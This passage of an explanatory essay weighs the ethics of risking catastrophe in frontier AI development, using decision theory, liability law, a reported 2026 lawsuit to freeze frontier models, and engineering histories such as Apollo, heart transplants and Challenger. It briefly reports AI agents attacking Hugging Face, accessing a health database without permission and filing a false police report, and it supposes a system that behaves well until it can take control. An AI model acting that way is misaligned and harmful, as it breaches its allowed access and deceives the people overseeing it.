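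Häggström, who also criticised Bostrom's case for launching early, compares the driver with Sam Altman when Altman was deciding whether to release GPT-5. He thinks Altman has an obligation to be more careful than the driver for three reasons: nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model, the stakes are far larger, and the driver at least asked.

The third difference supports Häggström most clearly. Larger stakes include larger benefits, which could justify more risk, and an unknown probability might turn out to be well below 1%. He answers the second point by arguing that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a system. OpenAI released GPT-5 that same month without a catastrophe, but that would have been likely even if the risk had been 10%.

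### A good gamble for one and a bad one for all

The taxi driver would die in the crash too, so a bad bet for his passengers is also a bad bet for him. A company can be in a different position. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of gaining 100 for its developer and a 10% chance of a loss to society of 2,000, of which the developer bears at most 50. The developer expects

(0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 50) = 85,

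while society as a whole, including the developer, expects

(0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 2,000) = −110.

Everyone else gains nothing if the project succeeds and loses 1,950 if it fails, an expected loss of 195. The developer would want to go ahead at any chance of failure below two thirds, but the project is worthwhile for society only if that chance is below about 4.8%. Even a developer that is honest and careful with its estimates, and knows all of these numbers, can gain by going ahead.

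In the example, the developer keeps the whole gain, but customers usually benefit from a new technology too. If success were worth 500 in total and the developer still earned 100 of it, the expected gain to society would be 250. Society would break even if success were worth about 222 in total, so the project benefits society if the developer keeps less than about 45% of the gain.

Even then, some people can lose. If success is worth 300 in total, society expects to gain 70, but the developer still expects to gain 85, so everyone else expects to lose 15.

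AI developers differ from the owners of a polluting factory in that a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill them too. This brings their interests closer to other people's, but not fully in line with them, because each developer risks one life, as everyone else does, but would probably get far more than an equal share of the wealth and influence that success would bring.

### Four ways to justify imposing a risk

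The original taxi jump is such a bad bet that it would be wrong even if the driver didn't need permission. A better case for comparing theories is a shared taxi carrying a driver, two strangers and a patient on the way to hospital. If they wait for the bridge, the patient has a 50% chance of survival. If they jump and land safely, they arrive five minutes earlier and his chance is 60%. The jump still has a 1% chance of killing all four, so it would raise the patient's overall chance to 59.4% and expose each of the others to a 1% risk of death.

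According to one theory, the driver should choose whatever has the greatest total expected benefit. The jump raises the patient's chance of survival by 9.4 percentage points and lowers that of each of the other three by one point, so every 16 attempts save one life on average. On this theory the driver should jump, and it doesn't matter that the strangers gain nothing.

If consent is necessary, the driver has to ask, and either stranger can refuse. This protects each person from being used for someone else's benefit. It also lets a stranger who faces a small risk block a much larger gain for the patient.

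The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a standard between these two, under which people may expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Suppose every driver may jump bridges for patients, and all passengers are equally likely to be the patient. Each passenger takes two rides as a stranger for every one as a patient, giving up two percentage points to gain 9.4. The system benefits all the passengers but not the drivers. A driver who made 50 such jumps would have about a 39% chance of dying, so a fair system would have to pay drivers very well or let them refuse.

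Contractualism, which the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, requires that an action be justifiable to each person separately. An action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Contractualists decide this by comparing individual complaints without adding them up. The patient would lose 9.4 points if the driver waited, and nobody else would lose more than one point if he jumped, so the patient has the stronger complaint.

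With a bus carrying 20 other people, the total would favour waiting, because 20 points lost is more than 9.4 gained. The individual complaints would stay the same. Some contractualists find this result unacceptable, and judge complaints by the harm people eventually suffer instead of the risk they faced beforehand. On their view, a passenger who dies in the crash has as strong a complaint as a patient who dies because the driver waited.

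The four theories also lead to different conclusions about AI. In the example where success is worth 300, the project has a positive total benefit but fails Hansson's test, because everyone except the developer expects to lose. The project could pass if the developer shared more of the gain. The developer would have to give the others about 217 if the project succeeded to offset their expected loss of 195.

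Contractualism can favour going ahead with a risky AI. Suppose a superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise give each person five more years of life. A young person with 60 years left would lose 1.5 years on average, while a sick person with one year left would gain 4.4. The sick person therefore has a stronger complaint against waiting than the young person has against going ahead. The result would change if slower research could also save the sick person. The comparison also leaves out future generations, whom contractualists find hard to include because people who never exist cannot complain.

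### Why consent would not forbid driving

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker makes a common objection to the view that imposing a risk without consent is always wrong. People impose small risks of death on others whenever they drive to work or talk to someone while they have the flu, and under this view they would have to stop. He concludes that anyone who argues about how large the risk is has already accepted that only consequences matter.

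The first part of the objection is right, and Häggström accepts it. He would not object if the taxi driver proposed a manoeuvre with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of killing everyone, and he notes that crossing a street has some tiny chance of starting a global catastrophe. But the objection's conclusion does not follow, because contractualists and Hansson also care how large a risk is. They reject adding up gains and losses without asking who gains and who loses.

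Driving largely meets their standards. Most people benefit from roads, even those who do not drive. Legislatures set speed limits, drivers need licences, and most countries require insurance. The risk is also small. The World Health Organization estimates that road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly one person in 7,000. A 2% chance of extinction would give each person the same risk of death as about 140 years of traffic at that rate.

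Häggström does not think medicine's rule of informed consent can govern technologies that affect everyone. A patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else from having one. If every person on Earth could veto an AI system, one refusal would stop it for everyone, and the same rule would have prevented much of the technological progress that made people richer. If people had no veto, some would face the risk without having agreed to it. Häggström cites Hansson's view that it would then be wrong to speak of informed consent, because individuals could not opt out.

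He asks for collective consent instead. This would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters who understood it well. He saw neither in 2025. He adds that consent matters even if nobody dies, because success would disrupt every part of the labour market and change the rest of society.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 came a little closer to this. The Associated Press reported that the Democrats who had won back control of Congress stressed the need to regulate AI (*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Boston 25 News). But voters chose between parties with positions on many other issues. The United States also has only about 4% of the world's population, and its voters cannot consent for the other 96%. Häggström wants regulation in the United States to be followed by binding international agreements, which would go some way towards including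 the rest of the world.

Häggström's account of how the companies began makes the lack of consent more striking. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar aim but did not trust DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later did not trust OpenAI. Each new group thought it unacceptable to leave decisions about superintelligence to the existing developers, then put itself in a position to make those decisions too.

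### How much risk the public would accept

In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in return for the benefits of AI. He put his own at 2%, arguing that other dangers threaten humanity anyway and that AI might save people from them. Häggström, who describes the proposal, says only that his own figure is far below the present level of risk, which he puts well into double digits in percent.

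A 2% risk of killing all eight billion people alive means about 160 million expected deaths. Even a one-in-a-million risk means 8,000, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He does not treat that number as decisive, because philosophers have found serious problems with multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses.

He also warns against applying the limit to each release separately, because small risks add up across companies as well as over time. If five chief executives each made seven releases at Aaronson's 2% limit, extinction would be more likely than survival.

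Decker believes that everyone alive would accept some risk of death if offered immortality in return. He points out that people already risk death every day for much smaller pleasures, but he offers no survey to support his guess. People who take everyday risks usually choose them for themselves, and do not put their children and all their neighbours in the same danger.

Häggström thinks a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race to superintelligence. He cites press reports of American opinion in 2023 and British opinion in 2025. These are better evidence than Decker's guess, but a regulator can't infer from support for slowing down what probability of catastrophe people would accept. Someone who wants developers to prove that a system is safe might accept a 1% risk or insist on one in a billion.

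A useful survey would therefore have to specify a probability of harm, the benefits, who would receive them, and what happens if developers wait. Someone who expects to get the same medicine ten years later will judge a 2% risk differently from someone who believes the alternative is never to have it.

Asking people how much risk they would accept would still leave open how to combine their answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of people would accept a 1% chance of extinction, 60% would accept 0.1%, and 95% would accept one in a million. A majority vote would allow a 0.1% risk, against the wishes of 40% of people. If everyone had a veto, the remaining 5% would block even a one-in-a-million risk.

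### When nobody can pay for the damage

The law usually deals with imposed risks by making whoever causes harm pay for it. If the developer in the example had to pay the full 2,000, it would expect to lose 110, exactly as society does, and it would not go ahead. But it can't pay more than it owns, so with assets of 50 it has almost as much reason to go ahead as if there were no liability. Liability would deter it only if it had assets of at least 900.

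Insurance could fill the gap. An insurer covering the whole loss would charge at least 200, more than the 90 the developer expects to earn, so requiring full insurance would stop the project. However, insurance against a large AI catastrophe may not be available. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" could lack the capacity or expertise to cover such a catastrophe.

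AI companies have little insurance even for ordinary claims. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had insured emerging AI risks for perhaps $300 million, though accounts of the figure differed. At about the same time, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in a single case. Insurers may catch up on claims of this kind, as they largely did with cyberattacks. But no amount of insurance would help if a catastrophe killed everyone, because nobody would be left to bring a claim or hear it.

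Courts could instead charge more for smaller accidents that come from the same carelessness. Suppose the project also has a 40% chance of causing a minor accident. An extra penalty of 500 for that accident would cost the developer 200 on average, equal to the expected loss from the catastrophe. The developer would need to be able to pay 500 rather than 2,000. This works if dangerous projects tend to have minor accidents first, but it would fail for a system that behaved well until it could take control.

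The best-known cost-benefit test of negligence comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under what lawyers now call the Hand rule, leaving out a precaution is negligent if

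B < P × L,

where P × L stands for the expected loss that the precaution would prevent.

Suppose a precaution costs the developer 20 and cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 5%. It prevents an expected loss of 100, so leaving it out is negligent. But the developer would gain only 7.5 from it, 5 from the better chance of success and 2.5 from the lower chance of losing its own assets. A court could find the developer negligent after a disaster, but the developer can lose no more than 50, so it has little reason to fear the verdict. Stopping altogether can also count as a precaution, one that gives up an expected gain of 90 to prevent an expected loss of 200.

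The Hand rule gives extreme results when everyone could die. At $10 million per life, close to the figures American regulators use, eight billion deaths would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A developer would then have to spend up to $80 billion, about what Anthropic raised in its share offering, to remove a one-in-a-million risk. Judges would have good reason to doubt any verdict that depended so heavily on a probability nobody can measure.

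The rule also does not cover consent or who receives the benefits. Breaking it makes a developer negligent, which is a lesser fault than recklessness.

### The suit to freeze frontier AI

If nobody can compensate the victims afterwards, a court would have to act before the harm occurs. Four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) asked for this on 12 November 2026, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court.

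They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices of many kinds. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they allege that five practices are unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement;
- building AI that equals or far exceeds human intelligence;
- releasing advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe;
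- releasing AI that breaks into other people's computers;
- releasing AI that its developers may be unable to contain.

The plaintiffs also allege that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites the attack on Hugging Face and several later incidents. The plaintiffs claim, for example, that AI agents accessed an Australian government health database without permission and submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police.

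Much of their case comes from the defendants' own warnings. They quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". They also cite Elon Musk's warning about "civilization destruction", a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could permanently destroy humanity, and Anthropic's statement about insurance. They argue from these statements that the companies know the danger and have no realistic plan to prevent it.

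The quotations are good evidence that the companies' leaders knew of a risk, but weaker evidence of its size, because Altman made his remark before OpenAI had built anything and Amodei's 25% covers more bad outcomes than extinction. The recent incidents may therefore matter more to a judge, because they involve actual harm from existing systems.

*AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want an immediate order that stops each defendant from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best current model. The order would bind five major rivals at once, which avoids some of the problems of one company stopping alone. However, it would not bind other developers, including those in China, and it would keep the current leader ahead.

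Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI* quotes Phil Aroneanu, director of the Irreplaceable Education Fund, who gave two conditions for ending the freeze. The technology must be under control, and Americans must have "a say and a stake in its future". The second condition combines consent with a share in the benefits. An injunction could give the public time to obtain both, but it would not itself be public consent, because it would come from a judge.

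The court may first have to decide whether these plaintiffs can sue. The Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. Boston 25 News reports that the four groups claim to have diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. Two months before the case began, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported lawyers' doubts about suing before a disaster happens.

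Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling and no formal answer from any defendant.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI three days later on the same two legal grounds. He faces fewer obstacles than the nonprofits because he does not have to show a loss of his own and his case centres on the Hugging Face attack. In The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had investigated the attack openly and strengthened its safeguards. He added that Bonta had singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory had found. No court has tested Bonta's allegations either.

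The companies also face a legal risk if they slow down together. Bot Mutiny notes a separate suit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google illegally agreed to slow AI development. If that claim succeeded, companies might need a government to authorise a joint pause or a court to order one.

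## Engineering projects that went ahead with unsolved safety problems

People have often committed to a new machine or operation before they knew how to make it safe. The Wright brothers, the engineers of the Apollo programme and the first heart transplant surgeons all did so, and are now famous for succeeding. NASA also did so with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 and killed seven people because of a fault its engineers had known about for years. We can compare these cases by asking what was unsolved at the start, how people worked on it, what harm a failure did, who had agreed to risk that harm, and whether the work could be stopped.

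### The Wright brothers and control in flight

When Wilbur and Orville Wright took up flying in 1899, other people had already built wings that could carry a person, but nobody could reliably steer a glider or level it after a gust. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal controlled his gliders by swinging his body from side to side. He made about 2,000 glides before his glider stalled in 1896 and he died in the crash. The British inventor Percy Pilcher died in a similar glider three years later.

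The Wright brothers could not work out on paper how to control an aeroplane, because the theory was inadequate and the published tables of lift were unreliable. They also did not want to learn to steer in a powered aeroplane, where a mistake could kill them. So they first tried their steering method, which twisted the wings, on a kite about five feet across. They flew their first full-size glider mostly as a kite, often with nobody aboard. When their second glider produced much less lift than the tables predicted, they built a wind tunnel and measured up to 200 small model wings. In the autumn of 1902 they made hundreds of glides in a third machine, low over soft sand. By the time they added an engine, in December 1903, they had solved most of the control problem.

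Samuel Langley, who had more money and a government grant, skipped most of this. After flying unmanned models successfully, he went straight to a full-size powered machine with a pilot. It fell into the Potomac River twice in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew.

At first, the Wright brothers risked mainly their own lives and could stop whenever they liked. Once they carried passengers, they risked other people's lives too. In 1908 a propeller broke while Orville was flying with Thomas Selfridge, an army officer, and Selfridge died in the crash. Selfridge had chosen to fly, but unlike the brothers, he had not spent years learning what could go wrong.

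### Apollo's unstable engine

In May 1961, when President Kennedy set the goal of landing people on the Moon within the decade, NASA had 15 minutes of crewed spaceflight experience. A year later it chose a plan that required bringing two spacecraft together in orbit, which nobody had done. Astronauts first did this in December 1965, in the Gemini programme. They practised close to Earth, where a crew that failed could come home, whereas a failed rendezvous near the Moon would have stranded two astronauts.

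A more stubborn problem was that pressure waves could wreck the rocket's main engine, the F-1, almost at once. A plate called the injector sprayed kerosene and liquid oxygen into the combustion chamber through about 6,300 holes. A pressure wave crossing the burning spray could make the fuel burn faster where it passed, which strengthened the wave. In the F-1, such waves spun round the chamber about 500 times a second. Oefelein and Yang (1993), in *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines*, report that 20 of the first 44 full-scale injector tests, in 1959 and 1960, became unstable spontaneously. So NASA knew about the problem before Kennedy's speech. According to Bilstein (1980), in *Stages to Saturn*, one of the president's science advisers reportedly warned in early 1961 that the engine might be too big to work.

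According to Aviation History, an F-1 rocket engine destroyed itself in a quarter of a second on a test stand on 28 June 1962. Two more engines had been lost by January 1963, when Brainerd Holmes, who ran NASA's crewed programme, asked whether to start on a backup. The engineers persuaded him that this would take people away from the problem. By then NASA and the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, had begun an all-out effort called Project First, which lasted four years and included about 2,000 of the roughly 3,200 full-scale tests in the engine's development.

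Wernher von Braun, who led the development of the rocket, admitted that nobody understood the instability well enough to design it away. Engineers had to work almost entirely by experiment, and a fix for one engine usually did not work on another. But they had a very good test. They set off a small bomb inside the chamber while the engine was running, then measured how long the engine took to settle. This spared them from running an engine hundreds of times to see how often it became unstable. The bomb held 13.5 grains of powder, less than a gram, and produced a pressure disturbance about as large as the chamber's average pressure. With the worst injectors, the engine stayed unstable until they cut off the fuel.

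Engineers tried 14 basic patterns of holes and 15 arrangements of baffles, which are copper walls that divide the injector's face into compartments. Three other changes, tested on different injectors, made the most obvious difference.

| Change to the injector | Average recovery before | Average recovery after |
|---|---|---|
| Larger fuel holes | Did not recover | 183 milliseconds |
| Fuel jets that met further from the plate | 183 milliseconds | 27 milliseconds |
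| Oxygen jets tilted away from the baffles | About 60 milliseconds | Under 13 milliseconds |

The larger holes made bigger, slower drops of fuel, which burned farther from the plate, where the waves had less effect. None of this worked reliably without baffles. At first the baffles reduced the engine's efficiency by about 3%, because some of the fuel had to cool them. The team chose them anyway, and later recovered the lost efficiency through other improvements.

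The final design had to recover within 45 milliseconds from a disturbance set off by a bomb. NASA reports that 65 of these engines flew on 13 Saturn V rockets between 1967 and 1973 without any instability. The bomb tests are better evidence of stability than the flight record because they showed how the engine responded to a disturbance. Even if each engine had a 4.5% chance of becoming unstable, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that all 65 would fly without instability.

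A Rocketdyne executive admitted in 1967 that the causes of the instability were "still not completely understood", as Bilstein reports. So the engineers had a tested remedy without a full theory. They could develop the remedy because the test used a real engine at full power, produced a clear result within a second, and put nobody in danger. A failure could destroy an engine at most. If they had never found a remedy, the United States would have missed its deadline, but no crew would have died in the search for one.

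### The fire in the Apollo cabin

NASA, working to the same deadline, treated another known danger far less carefully. Apollo's cabin held pure oxygen, in which many ordinary materials burn fiercely, and on the launch pad its pressure was slightly higher than outside. Engineers knew this made a fire more dangerous, but NASA had used pure oxygen throughout its two earlier crewed programmes, Mercury and Gemini, without a fire in a spacecraft.

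On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown inside the spacecraft. The rocket contained no fuel, so NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous. A fire broke out, probably from faulty wiring, and spread through nylon netting, foam and other materials in the cabin. The hatch opened inwards, and the rising pressure held it shut. All three men died before anyone could reach them.

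The astronauts were test pilots who had accepted the dangers of flying a new spacecraft, and Grissom had complained about the quality of this one. But they had no particular reason to think a rehearsal on the ground might kill them, and NASA could not have told them how likely that was, because it had not studied the risk properly.

NASA then stopped crewed flights for more than 20 months. Its engineers designed a hatch that opened outwards within seconds, replaced most of the flammable materials and protected the wiring. As they had already done with the engine, they deliberately provoked the failure they feared, this time by setting fires in a full-size mock-up of the cabin. Even the redesigned cabin burned too readily in pure oxygen at launch-pad pressure, so they switched to 60% oxygen and 40% nitrogen for the launch. They could have run such tests before the fire and learned of the danger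 without anyone dying.

### Heart transplants before ciclosporin

When Christiaan Barnard transplanted the first human heart, in Cape Town on 3 December 1967, surgeons largely knew how to sew a heart in but had not solved the problem of rejection. The drugs that stopped a patient's immune system from attacking the new heart also left him open to infection. Kidney surgeons faced the same difficulty, but heart patients had no equivalent of dialysis to fall back on if the transplant failed.

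Barnard had prepared for the surgery better than for what came afterwards. Cooper (2018) writes in *Christiaan Barnard* that Barnard practised on dogs but made little attempt to keep them alive, since he mainly wanted to perfect the technique. He spent three months in the United States, where he learned to manage rejection in kidney patients, and then did one kidney transplant himself. His two main assistants on the night had never seen a heart transplant, even in a dog.

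His patient, Louis Washkansky, died of pneumonia after 18 days. The doctors had mistaken shadows on his lungs for a reaction to rejection, so they gave him more of the drugs that weakened his immune system. Cooper reports that the autopsy found no rejection, whereas Masarone, Gravino and colleagues (2025), in *Heart Transplant*, list rejection as a cause of death. Either way, the doctors had no reliable way to tell rejection from infection, and treating the wrong one could kill the patient.

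Surgeons elsewhere did not wait for an answer. Fox and Swazey, in *Heart Transplant Moratorium*, count 105 transplants in 1968. Only about 40 of the patients in the year after Barnard's operation lived beyond the ninth day. EBSCO reports that 23 of the 166 people who had received a heart by the end of 1970 were still alive. According to Masarone and colleagues, 64 teams did those operations, an average of fewer than three each, so most teams had little chance to learn from their own mistakes. Norman Shumway's team at Stanford, which had studied transplants in dogs for years, did better, with 35% of its first 20 patients surviving for a year.

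Patients had a strong reason to accept these odds. Barnard compared them to a man chased by a lion to a river full of crocodiles. Hektoen International quotes him as adding, "But you would never accept such odds if there were no lion." A patient who was about to die could lose only weeks or months of life by having the operation. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with the first heart transplants therefore fits a dying person better than a healthy one.

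Their consent was less informed than it looks. According to CHISE's *Christiaan Barnard*, Barnard told Washkansky and his wife that the operation had an 80% chance of success, a figure that critics have called unfounded and misleading. The grandson of another early patient told the Sunday Times (2017) that it was hard then "to know what you were letting yourself in for". Washkansky had no other hope and might well have accepted a much lower figure, in which case Barnard did not need to give him a high one.

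The surgeons could stop, and most did. The Montreal Heart Institute suspended its heart transplants in January 1969. Masarone and colleagues write that the American Medical Association recommended a moratorium in 1970, while Medical Xpress (2017) calls the moratorium unofficial. For most of the 1970s, according to *History of Heart Transplantation*, only four centres continued their programmes. A hospital could stop without waiting for the others to agree, because its patients were in no more danger if another hospital carried on. Stopping also did patients little harm at first, since so few would have survived the operation for long.

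Two advances then made the operation much safer. In the early 1970s Philip Caves, a surgeon at Stanford, introduced a way to take small samples of heart tissue through a vein, so that doctors could detect rejection early. The second was ciclosporin, a drug that comes from a soil fungus and suppresses the immune system more selectively than earlier drugs. Surgeons first tried it in kidney transplants, and Stanford began to use it for hearts in 1980. One-year survival rose from under 50% to over 80%, and surgeons now carry out more than 5,000 heart transplants a year.

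Most surgeons gave up because their patients kept dying, and they learned by waiting while a few experienced teams kept operating. Nobody planned this, but it worked better than either a complete halt or the rush of 1968. A complete halt would probably have slowed the work on detecting rejection. If all 64 teams had carried on, many more patients would have died early, and ciclosporin would probably have arrived no sooner, because it did not come out of heart surgery.

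### Challenger and the eroding seals

Two solid-fuel boosters lifted the space shuttle off the ground. Each was built in segments, with rubber O-rings in the joints to keep hot gas from escaping. The rings were not supposed to erode at all. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas damaged one. It damaged more on later flights, and sometimes blew past a ring. By the summer of 1985 engineers were working on a better joint, but NASA kept flying with the old one.

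On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying because of the cold. The forecast was far below 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest earlier launch, and the engineers feared that the rubber seals in the booster joints would be too stiff to work. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers. On 28 January 1986 a joint failed shortly after ignition. Nobody could shut down a booster once it was burning, and the crew had no means of escape.

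The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the accident and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and managers gave the lowest. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

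Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights of all kinds, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature rocket, and that great care might bring the risk slightly below 1 in 100. NASA's officials replied that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". He could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or ought to be.

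The 24 successful flights before Challenger's last one did little to settle the disagreement, since a run that long had a 79% chance even if the engineers were right that the risk was 1 in 100 per flight. The shuttle's full record of 135 flights is much more informative. NASA lost two shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. The chance of losing at least two would be about 39% at a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, but about one in a million at 1 in 100,000.

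NASA could have learned this before a crash, because hot gas had already eroded the seals on earlier flights. In one case the erosion was a third as deep as the damage that had made a ring fail in an experiment, and officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not meant to crack at all. Nobody understood why the erosion was worse on some flights than on others, so nobody could say that it would stop at a third next time.

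He found the same habit with cracked turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines. NASA had apparently first required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as the engine it wanted to certify. A later rule let blades run for 1,375 seconds, the time at which cracks had appeared in one early case. Some people then argued that only a completely broken blade, not a cracked one, should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

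In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan described how NASA and Thiokol came to accept the erosion. She found that engineers had investigated the first damage seriously, judged that the joint could tolerate it, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. Further damage then no longer surprised them, and when it was slightly worse, they analysed it again and widened what they accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Each decision followed the official procedures and looked reasonable compared with the one before it, although nobody would have agreed at the start to fly with the damage they had accepted by 1985.

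If Vaughan is right, many people at NASA no longer saw a serious risk, which makes them look more negligent than reckless. In the popular account, by contrast, managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Vaughan did think that the schedule influenced what people at NASA regarded as normal. Her account also means that the engineers had taken part in the process until shortly before the launch, and when they finally objected, their earlier approvals counted against them.

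The seven crew members, including the schoolteacher Christa McAuliffe, had agreed to fly, but not all of them knew the risk. Feynman complained at the end of his appendix (reproduced in The Laboratorium, 2003) that NASA's figures encouraged ordinary citizens to fly as if the shuttle were as safe as an airliner. He thought McAuliffe may have understood the danger better than the managers did. Even so, consent to a risk of 1 in 100,000 does not cover a risk of 1 in 100.

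### What separated the successes from Challenger

The number of deaths does not distinguish the reckless projects from the rational ones. Far more people died after the early heart transplants than on Challenger, and the Apollo 1 fire killed three. Going ahead can also be rational without a complete understanding of the problem. Feynman wrote that nobody could be confident in the shuttle's seals without one, but NASA flew the F-1 engine safely without knowing exactly why its fuel had burned unstably.

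The F-1's engineers could rely on the engine because they had tried hard to make it fail. NASA had no comparable test of the booster joints. Engineers had fired test boosters horizontally and in milder weather than on the day of the accident, and the commission judged their test programme inadequate. Some of the missing evidence would have taken little effort to get. At a televised hearing, Feynman squeezed a piece of O-ring rubber in a clamp, put it in iced water and showed that it did not spring back when he released it. Thiokol's engineers had found much the same in the laboratory in 1985, but NASA did not set a launch condition based on the result.

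The projects also differed in how people responded to bad results. The F-1 engineers counted an unstable test as a failure and changed the design even if the engine survived, whereas a shuttle flight with damaged seals counted as a success if the shuttle came home. The heart surgeons had less room to reinterpret their results, because a patient's death is hard to describe as within the expected limits. A near miss is much easier to explain away, so people need to decide in advance how much damage would make them stop.

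NASA was able to stop both Apollo and the shuttle, but each time it did so only after people had died. It halted crewed Apollo flights in 1967 after the cabin fire, and it grounded the shuttle for 32 months after the Challenger accident, though it could have done so in 1985. The Apollo fire followed a run of flights without a fire, and the Challenger accident followed a run of safe flights with damaged seals. Apollo counts as a success today because it reached the Moon, but its managers were not immune to the mistake of treating past safe flights as proof of safety.

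Comparing how particular problems were handled is therefore more useful than comparing whole projects. The F-1 and the Apollo cabin belonged to the same programme, with the same deadline and much the same managers. Engineers deliberately provoked the danger in the engine and fixed it without killing anyone, but they did the same for the cabin only after three men had died.

### Remembered successes and forgotten failures

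These cases are a poor guide to how often such projects succeed, because people remember successes more readily than failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 projects go ahead with an unsolved safety problem and 30 succeed. If people remember 80% of the successes but only 20% of the failures, they will remember 24 successes and 14 failures. Successes will then make up 63% of the projects they remember, more than twice the true rate of 30%.

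The history of aviation seems more successful if it begins with the Wrights than if it begins with Lilienthal. Heart surgery also has forgotten failures. In 1964 James Hardy transplanted a chimpanzee's heart into a dying man, without success. In 1969 Denton Cooley implanted the first complete artificial heart to keep a patient alive until a transplant, and the patient died soon after the transplant. *Heart-lung transplantation* describes three attempts between 1968 and 1971 to transplant a heart and lungs together, in which no patient lived more than a few weeks.

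Hindsight also makes the successes look more predictable than they were. According to Science News' *50 years ago, a pessimistic view for heart transplants*, Barnard did not expect in 1968 that his patients would live for five years. More than half of today's patients live for ten. A drug like ciclosporin did turn up, but anyone who backed heart transplants at the time because they were sure it would had no good reason to be sure.

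The same bias could undermine the lesson about testing. Even if nine in ten successful projects tested their ideas safely first, that would mean little if nine in ten forgotten failures did too. Some failures do support the lesson. Langley put a pilot in a powered machine without first learning to control a glider. The builders of the N1, the Soviet Moon rocket, never fired its whole 30-engine first stage on the ground, and all four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed while that stage was still burning. But these failures are also famous, and it would be easy to choose them because they fit the lesson. Lilienthal fits less well, because he worked up gradually through some 2,000 glides and still died, without the practice having given him a better way to control the glider.

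Complete counts, such as those of the 166 early heart transplants and the 2,900 rocket flights, avoid this problem because they include the cases that nobody remembers. If the Saturn V had been only as reliable as the average of those rockets, there would still have been a 59% chance that all 13 launches avoided failure. So its good record could owe a fair amount to luck.

Feynman's figures for the shuttle's main engines give better evidence that engineers can fix problems as they go. The engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, mostly on test stands, and 13 of them came in the first half of that time. If the engines had not been improving, a split that uneven would have had only about a 1% chance of occurring. Feynman criticized NASA for designing the engines all at once instead of part by part, which made faults expensive to find and correct. The engines improved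 anyway, because the engineers could study each failure and run the engine again.

The decision to launch Challenger shows how dangerous it can be to leave out uneventful cases. The evening before the launch, managers and engineers looked only at the flights with damaged seals and saw no clear link with temperature, since some damage had occurred in warm weather too. They also had records of the flights without damage, but left them out because they seemed uninformative. The commission later added those flights. Seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300.

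After every accident described here, other people survived to investigate it and decide what to change. A project that killed everyone could never appear in such a count, because nobody would be left to record it. People will therefore always find that humanity has survived its new technologies so far, whether the risks were small or humanity was lucky.

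## Projects in which one failure could have been final

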